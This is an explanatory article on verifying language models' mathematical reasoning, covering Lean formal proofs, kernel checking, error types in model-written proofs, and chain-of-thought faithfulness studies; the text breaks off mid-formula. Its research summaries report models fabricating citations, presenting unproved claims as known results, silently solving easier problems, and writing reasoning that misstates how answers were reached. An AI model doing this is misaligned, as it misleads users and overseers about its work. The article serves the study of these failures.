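# Checking mathematical reasoning written in ordinary language: solution traces, formal proofs and the limits of final-answer checking

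## What are a solution trace, an informal proof and a formal proof?

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. On a mathematical problem, they write these steps in ordinary mathematical prose, the mixture of sentences and formulas found in textbooks and journals. A program can compare the number at the end with a known answer, and most training and testing has relied on this comparison, called final-answer checking. No program can check the prose itself by fixed rules. Mathematicians can also write an argument as a formal proof, which a program can check completely, but a person or a machine must first translate the prose into that form.

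In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, who built the theorem-proving system AlphaProof at Google DeepMind, call rigorously verifying language models' prose reasoning an active research challenge. They write that developers either match final answers against known solutions or compare a solution's steps with a reference proof, using systems that cannot be fully trusted. The coverage of these checks depends on which text they examine, and work on a single problem can produce several texts.

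### What a reasoning model writes

Suppose a model has to determine whether 357 × 911 is odd or even. It may begin multiplying, make a carrying error, start over, and then write that both factors are odd. This is its raw chain of thought. The model then gives a tidier, written-up solution: "Both factors are odd. A product of two odd numbers is odd, so this product is odd." The last word, "odd", is the final answer.

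A solution trace is the text a model produces on the way to an answer. People use the term for both the raw chain of thought and the written-up solution. The two can differ in length, order and content (for example, a lost carry may appear only in the raw chain of thought), so a claim about "the trace" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which text it refers to.

The raw chain of thought is plain text, as the programmer Armin Ronacher points out. The model writes it in a kind of scratchpad as part of its response. In GPT-OSS, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI has made public, special markers open an "analysis" channel and later a "final" channel, and a parser sends the contents of each to a different place.

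Providers differ in how much of a model's reasoning they show. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documentation describes replies with separate fields for the chain of thought and the answer. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning and offers a summary on request, so anyone checking the model's mathematics from outside has only the written-up solution and perhaps a summary. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* page, a reply may involve anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, each a word or a piece of one. In a sample usage record on that page, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were used for reasoning, leaving 162 for the text the user can read.

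A single research result can have a solution trace, an informal proof and a formal proof. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published the proof, a companion paper by outside mathematicians, and an abridged version of the model's chain of thought as separate documents. A formal version also exists; *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) lists the counterexample among notable AI formalization projects.

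### Informal proofs and formal proofs

An informal proof is an argument in ordinary mathematical prose that should convince a competent reader. Nearly every published proof is informal in this sense, so the word doesn't imply sloppiness. Authors can leave out more when their readers know more, so a research article can omit a step that a first-year textbook would explain in a paragraph. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) notes that informal proofs typically state only the key intermediate conclusions.

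A formal proof is a proof in a language with exact rules, in which a program can check every step. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, traces the idea to David Hilbert, who about a hundred years ago defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ ending with the theorem. Each Aᵢ must either belong to a fixed list of axioms or follow from two earlier entries, some statement Aⱼ and the implication "if Aⱼ then Aᵢ", so checking the sequence requires no mathematical judgement.

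Mathematicians accepted this as the official account of proof but kept writing their proofs in prose. Nesterov knows of no one who ever tried to submit a paper in Hilbert's format, because complete derivations are so long. In an example that Rothgang reproduces from a logic textbook, the derivation of one simple fact about groups fills a whole figure. Rothgang calls the method impractical on a large scale.

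Proof assistants made formal proof more or less practical. A proof assistant is software in which people, and now language models, write formal proofs and have them checked. The software fills in much of the routine detail, but a formal proof can still take a great deal of work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 human work-years and 500,000 lines. Autoformalization, the automatic translation of informal mathematics into a formal language, has since taken over much of that labour. Several proof assistants are in use, including Isabelle, Rocq and HOL Light. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular among mathematicians.

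### One theorem in prose and in Lean

Proving that the product of two odd numbers is odd requires a definition of "odd". *Parity and divisibility*, a textbook chapter that sets prose and Lean side by side, gives the usual definition, which is that an integer n is odd if there is an integer k such that n = 2k + 1. With this definition, an informal proof takes three lines.

> Let x and y be odd. Then x = 2a + 1 and y = 2b + 1 for some integers a and b. Multiplying out,
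>
> xy = (2a + 1)(2b + 1) = 4ab + 2a + 2b + 1 = 2(2ab + a + b) + 1,
>
> which has the required form, so xy is odd.

Even this proof has gaps, though no competent reader would object to them. The definition requires k to be an integer, but the proof leaves out the fact that 2ab + a + b is one. It also leaves out the laws of arithmetic that justify multiplying out.

In Lean the theorem and its proof look like this:

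```lean
import Mathlib

theorem odd_times_odd (x y : ℤ) (hx : Odd x) (hy : Odd y) :
    Odd (x * y) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hx
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hy
  use 2 * a * b + a + b
  rw [ha, hb]
  ring
```

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `import Mathlib` | Loads the library that contains the definition of `Odd`. |
| `theorem … := by` | States the theorem. `x` and `y` are integers (`ℤ`), `hx` and `hy` are names for the assumptions that they are odd, and the claim stands after the last colon. The word `by` opens the proof. |
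| `obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hx` | Unpacks the assumption that x is odd into an integer `a` and the fact `ha`, that x = 2a + 1. |
| `obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hy` | Does the same for y. |
| `use 2 * a * b + a + b` | Supplies the integer k that the definition demands for xy. It remains to show that xy = 2(2ab + a + b) + 1. |
| `rw [ha, hb]` | Rewrites that equation, with 2a + 1 in place of x and 2b + 1 in place of y. |
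| `ring` | Proves the equation from the laws of arithmetic. |

The two versions follow the same route. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* explains that informal proofs show the successive states of an argument, while formal proofs give the reasons for moving from one state to the next. The expression 4ab + 2a + 2b + 1 appears only in the prose, because the Lean text handles the algebra with a single word, `ring`. Lean also closes the gap about integers automatically, because `a` and `b` are recorded as integers and Lean defines addition and multiplication of integers to give integers.

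### What the kernel checks

Commands such as `obtain` and `ring` are tactics, programs that change the current list of assumptions and goals. Tactics can be long and complicated, and they may contain bugs, but Lean is designed so that these bugs don't lead it to accept an invalid proof. The tactics build a proof term, an object that encodes the entire argument from axioms to conclusion (Hubert et al.). A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks the proof term. According to Lean's reference manual, this is all the kernel does.

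For the theorem above, the proof term is essentially a function that takes two integers, with proofs that each is odd, and returns a pair consisting of the integer 2ab + a + b and a proof that the equation holds for it. The `ring` tactic generates that second proof as a series of applications of basic laws, which would be tedious to read. The kernel checks the whole term by fixed rules to confirm that it proves exactly the statement in the theorem line, and it would reject a faulty series from `ring`.

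BookOfProofs' *Product of Two Odd Numbers*, from an online collection, proves the same theorem in the same way, with k and l for a and b, but it wrongly expands (2k + 1)(2l + 1) as 2(kl + k + l) + 1, omitting a factor of 2 before kl. For k = l = 1, the left side is 9 and the right side is 7. The error is easy to miss because the wrong expression is also plainly odd and the conclusion is the expected one. In Lean, writing `use a * b + a + b` would leave a false equation to prove, `ring` would stop with an error, and there would be no proof term for the kernel to accept.

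If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms that it uses. Lean's manual states explicitly that the software cannot establish whether this is the theorem its author had in mind. For example, if a file defined `Odd` to mean "divisible by 3", the kernel would still accept a correct proof about products of `Odd` numbers.

That makes the definitions important, and most Lean projects take theirs from Mathlib, Lean's main shared library. Mario Carneiro started it in 2017 with Johannes Hölzl, using parts of Lean's core library. In August 2026, Rothgang counted 770 contributors, 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated. People must review every addition before it goes in, and 28 maintainers make the final decision. Because the kernel checks the proofs, reviewers can focus on whether a definition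 matches the intended concept and whether a theorem is general enough to be useful elsewhere.

Anyone can cite a Mathlib theorem instead of proving it again, and Mathlib already contains the theorem on odd numbers as `Odd.mul`, as LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Ring.Parity* shows. With it, the whole proof above shrinks to `hx.mul hy`. Mathlib's version holds not just for the integers but in any semiring, a number system with addition and multiplication in which subtraction may be missing and the order of multiplication may matter. The `ring` tactic does not work in that general setting, so the library proof spells out the algebra in eleven rewriting steps, each with the name of the law it uses. The prose proof covers roughly the same steps with the phrase "multiplying out".

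### Three questions about a solution

When someone calls a model's solution "correct", they may be answering any of three questions.

1. Is the final answer right?
2. Is the theorem true?
3. Is this particular argument valid?

"Theorem" here means any general statement that the solution claims to prove or relies on. Working mathematicians call an argument valid if every step follows from the assumptions, earlier steps or established results.

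Even in school arithmetic, an invalid argument can give the right answer. For example, cancelling the two sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, although cancelling digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction.

A right answer can also rest on a false theorem. Suppose a solver is asked whether 151 is prime. The solver writes 151 as 10² + 10 + 41, claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive integer n, and concludes that 151 is prime. The answer is correct, but the theorem fails at n = 40, which gives 1681 = 41 × 41.

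A solver can also give a valid argument for a true statement and still get the final answer wrong, for example by deriving x = 3 and then answering 3 because they overlooked that the problem asked for x².

The BookOfProofs page states a true theorem, but its argument is invalid if the displayed equation is read as written. Most teachers would call the error a typo and take off a mark at most. A strict grader would have to say that the equation is false and that the conclusion depends on it. How much a repairable slip should count depends on grading convention, so competent graders can give different marks while agreeing on the mathematics.

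The one firm logical link among the three questions is that a valid argument for a theorem guarantees that the theorem is true. An argument for a true theorem can still be invalid, as the BookOfProofs page illustrates, and an invalid argument is not evidence that its conclusion is false. When a problem asks for a proof, checking the final answer doesn't help, because the problem already states the conclusion. For example, every attempt at "Show that the product of two odd numbers is odd" ends with the same statement, whether the argument is good or bad.

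A formal proof of a theorem also doesn't show that an informal proof of the same theorem is correct. `Odd.mul` establishes the theorem beyond reasonable doubt, but the equation in BookOfProofs is still wrong by a factor of 2 in one term.

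## Why can a program not check a solution written in ordinary language?

Computer algebra software would catch the missing factor of 2 on the BookOfProofs page if someone typed in both sides of the equation. But a proof consists of sentences, and a formula's role depends on the sentence it appears in. "Let x = 2a + 1" is a definition, "suppose x = 2a + 1" is an assumption, and "hence x = 2a + 1" is a claim that needs a reason. To check the argument, a program would have to determine the role of each formula, what each claim depends on, and whether the reason for it is good enough. Language models are programs that can read such sentences and judge the proof, but two runs on the same proof can reach different verdicts.

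A lot of new mathematics depends on arguments written in prose. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. For the others, at least part of the argument exists only in prose. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

### Exact meaning and self-contained parts

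*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) attributes the ease of checking formal proofs to two properties, semantic precision and modularization. Semantic precision means that the grammar and rules of the language give every step exactly one interpretation. Modularization means that a formal proof consists of self-contained units, such as lemmas and propositions, each with explicit premises and an explicit conclusion.

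The Lean theorem on odd numbers has both properties. Its first lines list everything the proof may use. When a later proof applies the theorem, the kernel only needs to confirm that the later proof supplies two odd integers, not recheck the algebra. A proof with a hundred lemmas therefore takes a hundred small checks, and someone can fix an error in one lemma without rewriting the rest.

Careful authors can come close to this in prose by numbering their lemmas, stating their hypotheses and defining their terms. But nothing forces them to, and even they rely on readers to fill in a great deal.

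### What the words leave open

The sentence "There is a prime greater than n for every integer n" can mean that each integer n has some larger prime, which is true, or that a single prime exceeds all integers, which is false. Mathematicians choose the first reading without noticing, because they know it is true. This habit is risky when checking a proof, because someone who always picks the true reading will miss the error when the writer meant the false one.

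A single word can also contain several claims. To show that 25 is the greatest value of x(10 − x), a solver must show that the expression never exceeds 25 and that some x gives exactly 25. A solution that proves only the upper bound can look finished in prose. *The formal-imo benchmark*, a collection of olympiad problems in Lean, treats these two claims as separate implicit parts of the question. Problem statements also leave open choices about how to write them in Lean. In *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, Myers proposes common rules for doing so, partly because he was dissatisfied with the lack of documented ones.

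A solution can omit a premise it needs. Suppose a solver starts from x² = 5x, divides by x and concludes that x = 5. The division requires x to be nonzero, so the solver has lost the solution x = 0, though no equation before the last line is false. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more advanced example, in which a writer differentiates a function known only to be continuous.

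The phrase "without loss of generality" means that the writer will treat one case because the others follow from it, usually by symmetry. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* lists it among the strategies that suit human readers but resist formalization. Suppose someone wants to prove that

a²b + b²c + c²a ≥ ab² + bc² + ca²

for all positive a, b and c. Replacing a by b, b by c and c by a leaves both sides unchanged, so the writer assumes, "without loss of generality", that a ≥ b ≥ c. The left side minus the right side equals (a − b)(b − c)(a − c). Under the assumption, none of these factors is negative, and the proof seems complete. But the inequality is false: for a = 3, b = 1 and c = 2, the left side is 23 and the right side is 25. Rotating the letters allows the writer to assume that a is the largest, but the order of b and c is a real restriction.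 Mathlib has a `wlog` tactic for such arguments, and it requires a proof that the remaining cases reduce to the chosen one. Here no such proof exists.

Pictures raise a similar problem, because a reader can see that something holds in the drawing without knowing whether it holds in general. Litterick, Vernitski and Woods (2026), in *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software*, discuss mappings drawn as lines between two circles, one inside the other, with the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 placed clockwise around each. A mapping preserves orientation if one can draw its lines without any crossing. Checking three numbers at a time is not enough to establish this. The mapping that sends 0, 1, 2, 3 to 0, 1, 0, 1 passes every such check, but some of its four lines must cross.

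The exact definition uses counting instead of a picture. At most one step may go down in a single trip around the list of images and back to the start. The list 0, 1, 0, 1 has two downward steps, one in the middle and one from the last 1 back to the first 0, but any three of its entries, taken in order, have only one. This counterexample is well known to specialists, but two published papers overlooked it and needed corrections.

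### Steps left to the reader

Writers use "clearly", "obviously" and "trivially" for steps they expect readers to supply. In the proof about odd numbers, "clearly 2ab + a + b is an integer" would be fair. An example of misuse from Guo and colleagues is "The series obviously converges because terms get smaller." The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … also get smaller, but their sum grows without limit. A program can easily find the word "obviously", but to tell fair use from misuse, it would have to work out whether the step is valid.

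Two solutions to the same problem can differ in how much they spell out. In the preface to his *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, Chen (2024) warns that his solutions tend to be terser than the official ones, and that he often uses "standard" theory that beginners may not know.

Graders also don't share a fixed threshold for how much a proof may omit. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two grading policies. Under the policy for olympiad solutions, omitting a nontrivial argument that the result needs is a substantial error, even if the intended strategy is apparent. Under the policy for expert-level solutions, the same omission is minor if the solution states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has found a reason the route fails. A proof that skips a hard lemma can therefore fail under the first policy and pass under the second.

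Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, show how much the same argument can vary in detail. They asked three language models to re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* and compared the proofs' citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation. About 40% of the models' citations went to definitions, postulates and "common notions" (general axioms such as "the whole is greater than the part"). The share in Heath's text was 13%, partly because some premises stay implicit, so a program that required a citation for every step would reject much of Euclid. In three runs with Claude Opus 4.6, about 68% of the final proofs followed the same logical path as Heath's and differed only in how finely they cited their premises.

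### Conditions stated somewhere else

Even when every sentence is clear, a step may depend on text that is pages away or in another book. For example, the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM–GM) states that (a + b)/2 is at least √(ab) if a and b are not negative. It fails for a = b = −1, where (a + b)/2 is −1 and √(ab) is 1. A writer who cites the inequality usually writes just "by AM–GM", whether or not the condition holds. In Lean, a proof that applies the inequality must also supply a proof that a and b are not negative.

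*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a less obvious case, apparently from problem 6 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to share m cupcakes among n people so that each person's share is worth at least 1 to that person. The solution relied on Hall's theorem, which gives a condition under which everyone in one group can have a separate partner from another group. But the writer had defined the matching between people and single cupcakes, and a person may need several cupcakes to reach a value of 1. The theorem is true and famous, so citing it looks reassuring, but in that form it was irrelevant to the problem. To defend a high mark, a grader had to assume that the writer had corrected the definition partway through without saying so, which the text did not support.

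Assumptions also have a limited range. A paper may open a section with "In this section, let S be a vector space", an example that Barkallah and colleagues use, and the reader has to remember where the section ends. In a proof by contradiction, forgetting where an assumption ends can turn a valid step into a false theorem. One version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes supposes that p₁, …, pₖ are all the primes. None of them divides p₁p₂⋯pₖ + 1, so under this assumption that number must itself be prime, which is a contradiction. A reader who forgets the assumption may conclude that the product of the first k primes, plus one, is always prime. But 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031 = 59 × 509, which is not prime. Lean attaches each assumption to the part of the proof where it applies, and removes it when that part ends.

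### A flawed solution to an olympiad problem

Barkallah and colleagues give an example in which a lemma changes meaning between its proof and its use. Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad is about functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers. For every x and y, at least one of two equations must hold:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

The problem is to find the smallest number c such that, for every function of this kind, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values as r varies. The answer is 2.

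The researchers had a language model divide a flawed solution into numbered parts. In that version, Lemma 4.2 establishes that a certain set S cannot contain both d and −d (for nonzero d, since 0 is its own negative). The proof of Lemma 5.1 then uses this result as if all nonzero elements of S had the same sign. Written out, the two statements are:

| | Statement |
|---|---|
| What Lemma 4.2 establishes | For every nonzero d, if d is in S, then −d is not in S. |
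| What the proof of Lemma 5.1 uses | For all nonzero a and b in S, the product ab is positive. |

The second statement implies the first, because d and −d have a negative product. The first does not imply the second, because the set {1, −2} contains a positive and a negative number but no number together with its negative. Lemma 4.2 rules out opposite signs only for numbers of equal size.

A person reading the solution from start to finish can easily miss this. By the time they reach Lemma 5.1, they probably remember the gist of Lemma 4.2, something like "S can't have it both ways with signs", which fits both statements. The solution also presents the stronger version as a reminder of something already proved, so the reader may not think to check it again. The later reasoning can follow correctly from the stronger version without any line looking wrong.

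Checking the claim against the known answer would not help either. If S is the set of values of f(r) + f(−r), as the problem suggests, then S contains 0, because f(0) = 0. Since the answer is 2, S has at most one other element, so its nonzero elements all have the same sign. The stronger statement would then be true, and a reader would find no counterexample among functions that satisfy the condition. But the solution cannot rely on the answer at this stage, because it is supposed to prove that answer.

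Barkallah and colleagues point out that when a proof has no self-contained parts, a checker has to keep track of the whole argument and follow long chains of dependencies, which gets harder as proofs get longer. When they placed the exact statement of the earlier result next to the proof of Lemma 5.1, a language model flagged the jump. In Lean the substitution would fail immediately, because a proof of the first statement does not have the form the second requires.

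### Kinds of error in model-written proofs

Many of these obstacles appear as errors in proofs by language models. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) provided an early classification. Four experts with olympiad experience graded proofs by eleven models, all since superseded, for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They assigned the first failure in each failed proof to one of four classes.

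- Logic errors, the most common class, are fallacies and unjustified leaps. Claude 3.7 had two possible choices for a root of a polynomial and argued that no single coefficient could be zero under both. It concluded that one of the choices would make every coefficient nonzero. But the first choice might make one coefficient zero, and the second choice a different one.
- Assumption errors bring in something unproved or false. In a geometry problem, o3-mini tacitly took a point C to lie outside a certain circle. The problem asked for a proof that C is the midpoint of a chord of that circle, which would place it inside.
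- Creativity errors are strategies that cannot work. In a problem about a game, most models argued that Bob wins, although Alice has a winning strategy.
- Algebra and arithmetic errors are critical miscalculations. They were fairly rare in most models.

The graders also noticed habits across these classes. Models checked a pattern in small cases and then claimed it held in general, and o3-mini often called essential steps "trivial". Gemini 2.5 Pro frequently cited theorems that the graders could not find.

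Guo and colleagues used a finer scheme of ten error types on 200 proof problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level. Invalid deductions, hidden assumptions, vague arguments and incomplete proofs dominated the errors of all ten models they tested. These proportions need some caution because an LLM grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned the error types, and the human check covered only whether a proof passed or failed. The grader was also strict enough to mark a proof incomplete for correctly using a theorem it classed as unfamiliar.

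On harder problems, proofs often lack the central idea. *ComBench* (2026) examined olympiad combinatorics proofs that did not earn full credit. In 41.2% of them, the main fault was that the argument's core mechanism was missing. Another 20.0% proved or optimized the wrong statement.

The best-documented failures in research mathematics come from the ten questions in *First Proof*, which Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) took from their own unpublished work. They later added comments on each question. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) derives four types of failure from these comments.

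| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example from *First Proof* |
|---|---|---|
| Citation fabrication | The model invents a paper or a lemma. | In a topology question, several attempts cited lemmas that do not exist in the paper they named. |
| Premise smuggling | The model presents an unproved claim as background knowledge. | In a question about a probability measure from quantum field theory, the model called a false claim a "fundamental result". |
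| Silent reformulation | The model solves an easier problem without announcing the change. | In a combinatorics question, some attempts replaced the specified polynomials with a better-known kind. |
| Local-to-global gap | Each local step works, but nothing shows that the pieces fit together. | In a geometry question, the model smoothed a surface near each corner and never checked that the smoothed pieces were compatible. |

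Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then examined by hand eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three of the questions. They confirmed no invented citations, but all eight proofs relied on at least one important claim without justification. Such a small audit of a mid-range model can't establish how common the problem is in stronger systems, but it illustrates how the problem escapes detection. The two authors searched the proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and a language model then judged each hit. This procedure caught the problem in four proofs but missed it in the other four, where, for example, Gemini had applied a real theorem in a setting that its hypotheses did not cover.

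Errors of the same type can do different amounts of damage, so *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) separates fatal errors, which leave the conclusion unproved, from recoverable ones, which a small correction can fix without changing the strategy. Proving only one direction of an equivalence is fatal, while a slip in notation is recoverable. By this standard, the missing 2 on the BookOfProofs page is recoverable, but the jump from Lemma 4.2 to Lemma 5.1 is fatal unless the writer can find a separate argument about signs.

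Errors have become rarer on familiar material. In the study of Euclid, experts confirmed seven to ten faulty proofs in each of Claude Opus 4.6's runs of 465 proofs. An automated check found none in the proofs by two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. But Euclid's theorems are among the best known in mathematics, so the result may not carry over to new research.

### Why fluent writing is no evidence of validity

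People who write fluently in the style of a research field have usually spent years learning it, so readers tend to treat polished writing as a sign of competence. Language models learn this style from large amounts of text, and they can produce numbered lemmas and phrases like "it follows that" whether or not the reasoning is valid. A valid proof and an invalid one may differ only in a single hypothesis and read equally well.

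In the quantum field theory question, for example, the model had to determine whether a certain measure and a shifted copy of it are equivalent, meaning that they assign probability zero to the same events. The model began with the false claim that the measure is equivalent to a simpler, well-understood one. The rest of the proof followed correctly from that claim, but the final answer was wrong. A reader who judged the proof by how smoothly each line led to the next would have found little to object to.

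Among the models that Petrov and colleagues tested, o3-mini and o1-pro wrote some of the clearest solutions but were among the three lowest scorers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came second despite serious problems with presentation. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, so their confidence did not show whether a solution was correct either. Detail can also mislead. Referees for *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) often found that models had worked out the routine parts meticulously and glossed over the hardest steps.

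Poor writing is not evidence of an error, either. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) had experts grade correctness and exposition separately on ten new research problems. The best system solved nine, but a third of its responses received negative average scores for exposition.

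## Does the visible reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

People read a written solution to check whether it is valid and to learn how the solver found the answer. A solution is faithful if its steps are the ones that produced the answer. A solution can be valid or faithful without being both.

A problem from the 2024 Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates, asks for all positive integers n for which there are positive integers a, b and c with

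2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ.

For n = 1 there are solutions, such as a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2. Suppose a solver tries a few numbers with n = 2, finds nothing that works, and guesses that n = 1 is the only possibility. The guess is right. If the solver writes down exactly what happened, the solution is faithful but not valid. Now suppose the solver leaves out the guessing and hands in this argument instead:

> For n = 2, comparing remainders after division by 3 shows that a, b and c are all multiples of 3. For n ≥ 3, comparing powers of 2 shows that all three are even. In either case, dividing a, b and c by the common factor gives a smaller solution with the same n. Repeating this would give smaller and smaller positive integers forever, which is impossible.

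This solution is valid, but it does not accurately describe how the answer was found. Mathematicians do the same in their papers, which rarely record the false starts and lucky guesses behind a theorem.

A reasoning model's raw chain of thought is more plausibly faithful than its written-up solution, because the model produces the chain of thought before answering and can use it to reach the answer. Whether it is faithful in practice has to be tested experimentally.

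### Shortcuts in competition solutions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested six models on 215 Putnam problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, answered the problem above correctly. For n = 2 it tried a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, saw that they failed, and then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n ≥ 2, though its solution contains no such examination. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a separate chat, it called the deduction invalid.

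The researchers couldn't directly check which computation produced a model's answer, so they used a kind of proof by contradiction. They assumed that the written steps had produced the answer, then looked for a step that could not have done so. They excluded problems with easily guessed answers, such as yes or no, and kept only solutions with the right answer. A language model identified the steps that the stated argument depended on and answered eight yes-or-no questions about each. The researchers then read the flagged solutions themselves.

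They found these shortcuts in all three pairs of models they compared. Each pair had a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same developer. The share of correct solutions containing shortcuts was about 17 percentage points lower for the reasoning models. When a stronger language model did the flagging, the gap was about 19 points.

The shortcuts also appeared on the 2024 exam, which came out after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers cannot be the only explanation. When the models solved the affected problems again, 65% of the new solutions contained a shortcut, compared with a base rate of 18.8%, so the shortcuts were not random slips.

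A weakness of the method is that a model may recognize a bad step when asked about it but have missed it while writing, which would make the step an honest mistake. The Putnam example is more convincing than most because the text describes work that does not appear anywhere.

The same researchers also found unfaithful reasoning by asking a question in both directions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model compared hemispheres and answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually answered no again, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument seems acceptable alone, but no single rule supports both. Across 4,834 such pairs, the share with a systematic contradiction ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking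 to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. These models are all old now, and the questions are factual, so the rates are weak evidence about how current models do mathematics.

### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

Another common test adds a hint to the question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version. A model answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is a randomly chosen option that the model did not pick the first time. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch. Many studies then count the reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint.

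As *Thought Branches* (2025) notes, earlier work found that hints shift models' answers even when the reasoning never mentions the hints. A hint might make a model write nonsense it would otherwise reject, or it might slightly bias many small judgements in the same direction. *Thought Branches* proposes to tell these apart by resampling, which means cutting the reasoning off after a given sentence, letting the model continue many times, and recording how the answers change from one cut to the next.

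*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, the hint may lead a model to consider a fact it had overlooked, and that fact may lead it to B. The written reasoning is then incomplete, but its steps did produce the answer. Searching the text for the word "professor" can't distinguish such reasoning from a made-up justification. The search can also mislead in the other direction, because a model may mention a hint that didn't influence it.

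That study tested models with at most eight billion parameters on general science and common-sense questions, so it does not measure how often hints steer mathematical work. The same thing could easily happen in mathematics, though, since a model told "the answer is 2" can write a derivation designed to reach 2.

### Answers that do not need the written steps

Some answers don't depend on visible steps. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, switched off the reasoning of 13 models and had them answer immediately. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 98.5% of multiplications of two four-digit numbers and 99.8% of problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations. If such a model were asked to show its work, it could correctly write out every line of the long multiplication taught in school, but that would be no evidence that it had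 multiplied that way.

Several models did better when meaningless text was inserted between the question and the answer. Inserting the numbers from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on the multiplications from 71.8% to 81.8%. The numbers were the same for every problem, so they carried no information about any of them. The extra text may give the model room for more internal computation. That can't be the whole explanation, because in one test of another model the benefit remained even when the researchers prevented the inserted text from drawing on the question. The gains were also small compared with those from ordinary written reasoning.

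Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, checked whether errors in the written steps carry over to the answer. They trained a small model to write its reasoning in a code-like format, which let a program recompute the arithmetic. On medical formulas, the written calculation failed the check in 49% of cases, but the final answer was right about as often when the calculation failed (84%) as when it passed (83%). If the model had taken its answers from those calculations, one would expect the errors to lower its accuracy. However, some errors may have been too small to matter, because the scoring allowed answers to be slightly off.

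Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports similar findings for longer reasoning. A 2025 study of open models on benchmark mathematics questions found that 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answer. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati compares the traces to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words matter less than what they help one remember. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses some of the best-known critical results, by researchers at Apple, as the product of a training quirk in now-obsolete models.

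How much the visible reasoning contributes to the answer seems to depend heavily on the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small programs called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity as it wrote. On easy questions that mostly required recall, the probes could predict the answer long before the text revealed it, and stopping early cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On hard science questions, it cut the text by at most 30%. Moments where the text changed course, such as "wait" or "aha", occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes also showed a large shift. The long chain of thought behind a research proof is therefore more likely to contribute to the answer than the short reasoning behind a school exercise. But even when a model needs the text to reach its answer, it may use that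 text differently from how a reader would understand it.

### How readable the raw reasoning remains

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, examined what happens to the language when only the final answer earns a reward. For a problem x with the right answer y, the expected reward is the probability of giving y, added up over every possible chain of thought z:

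π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z).

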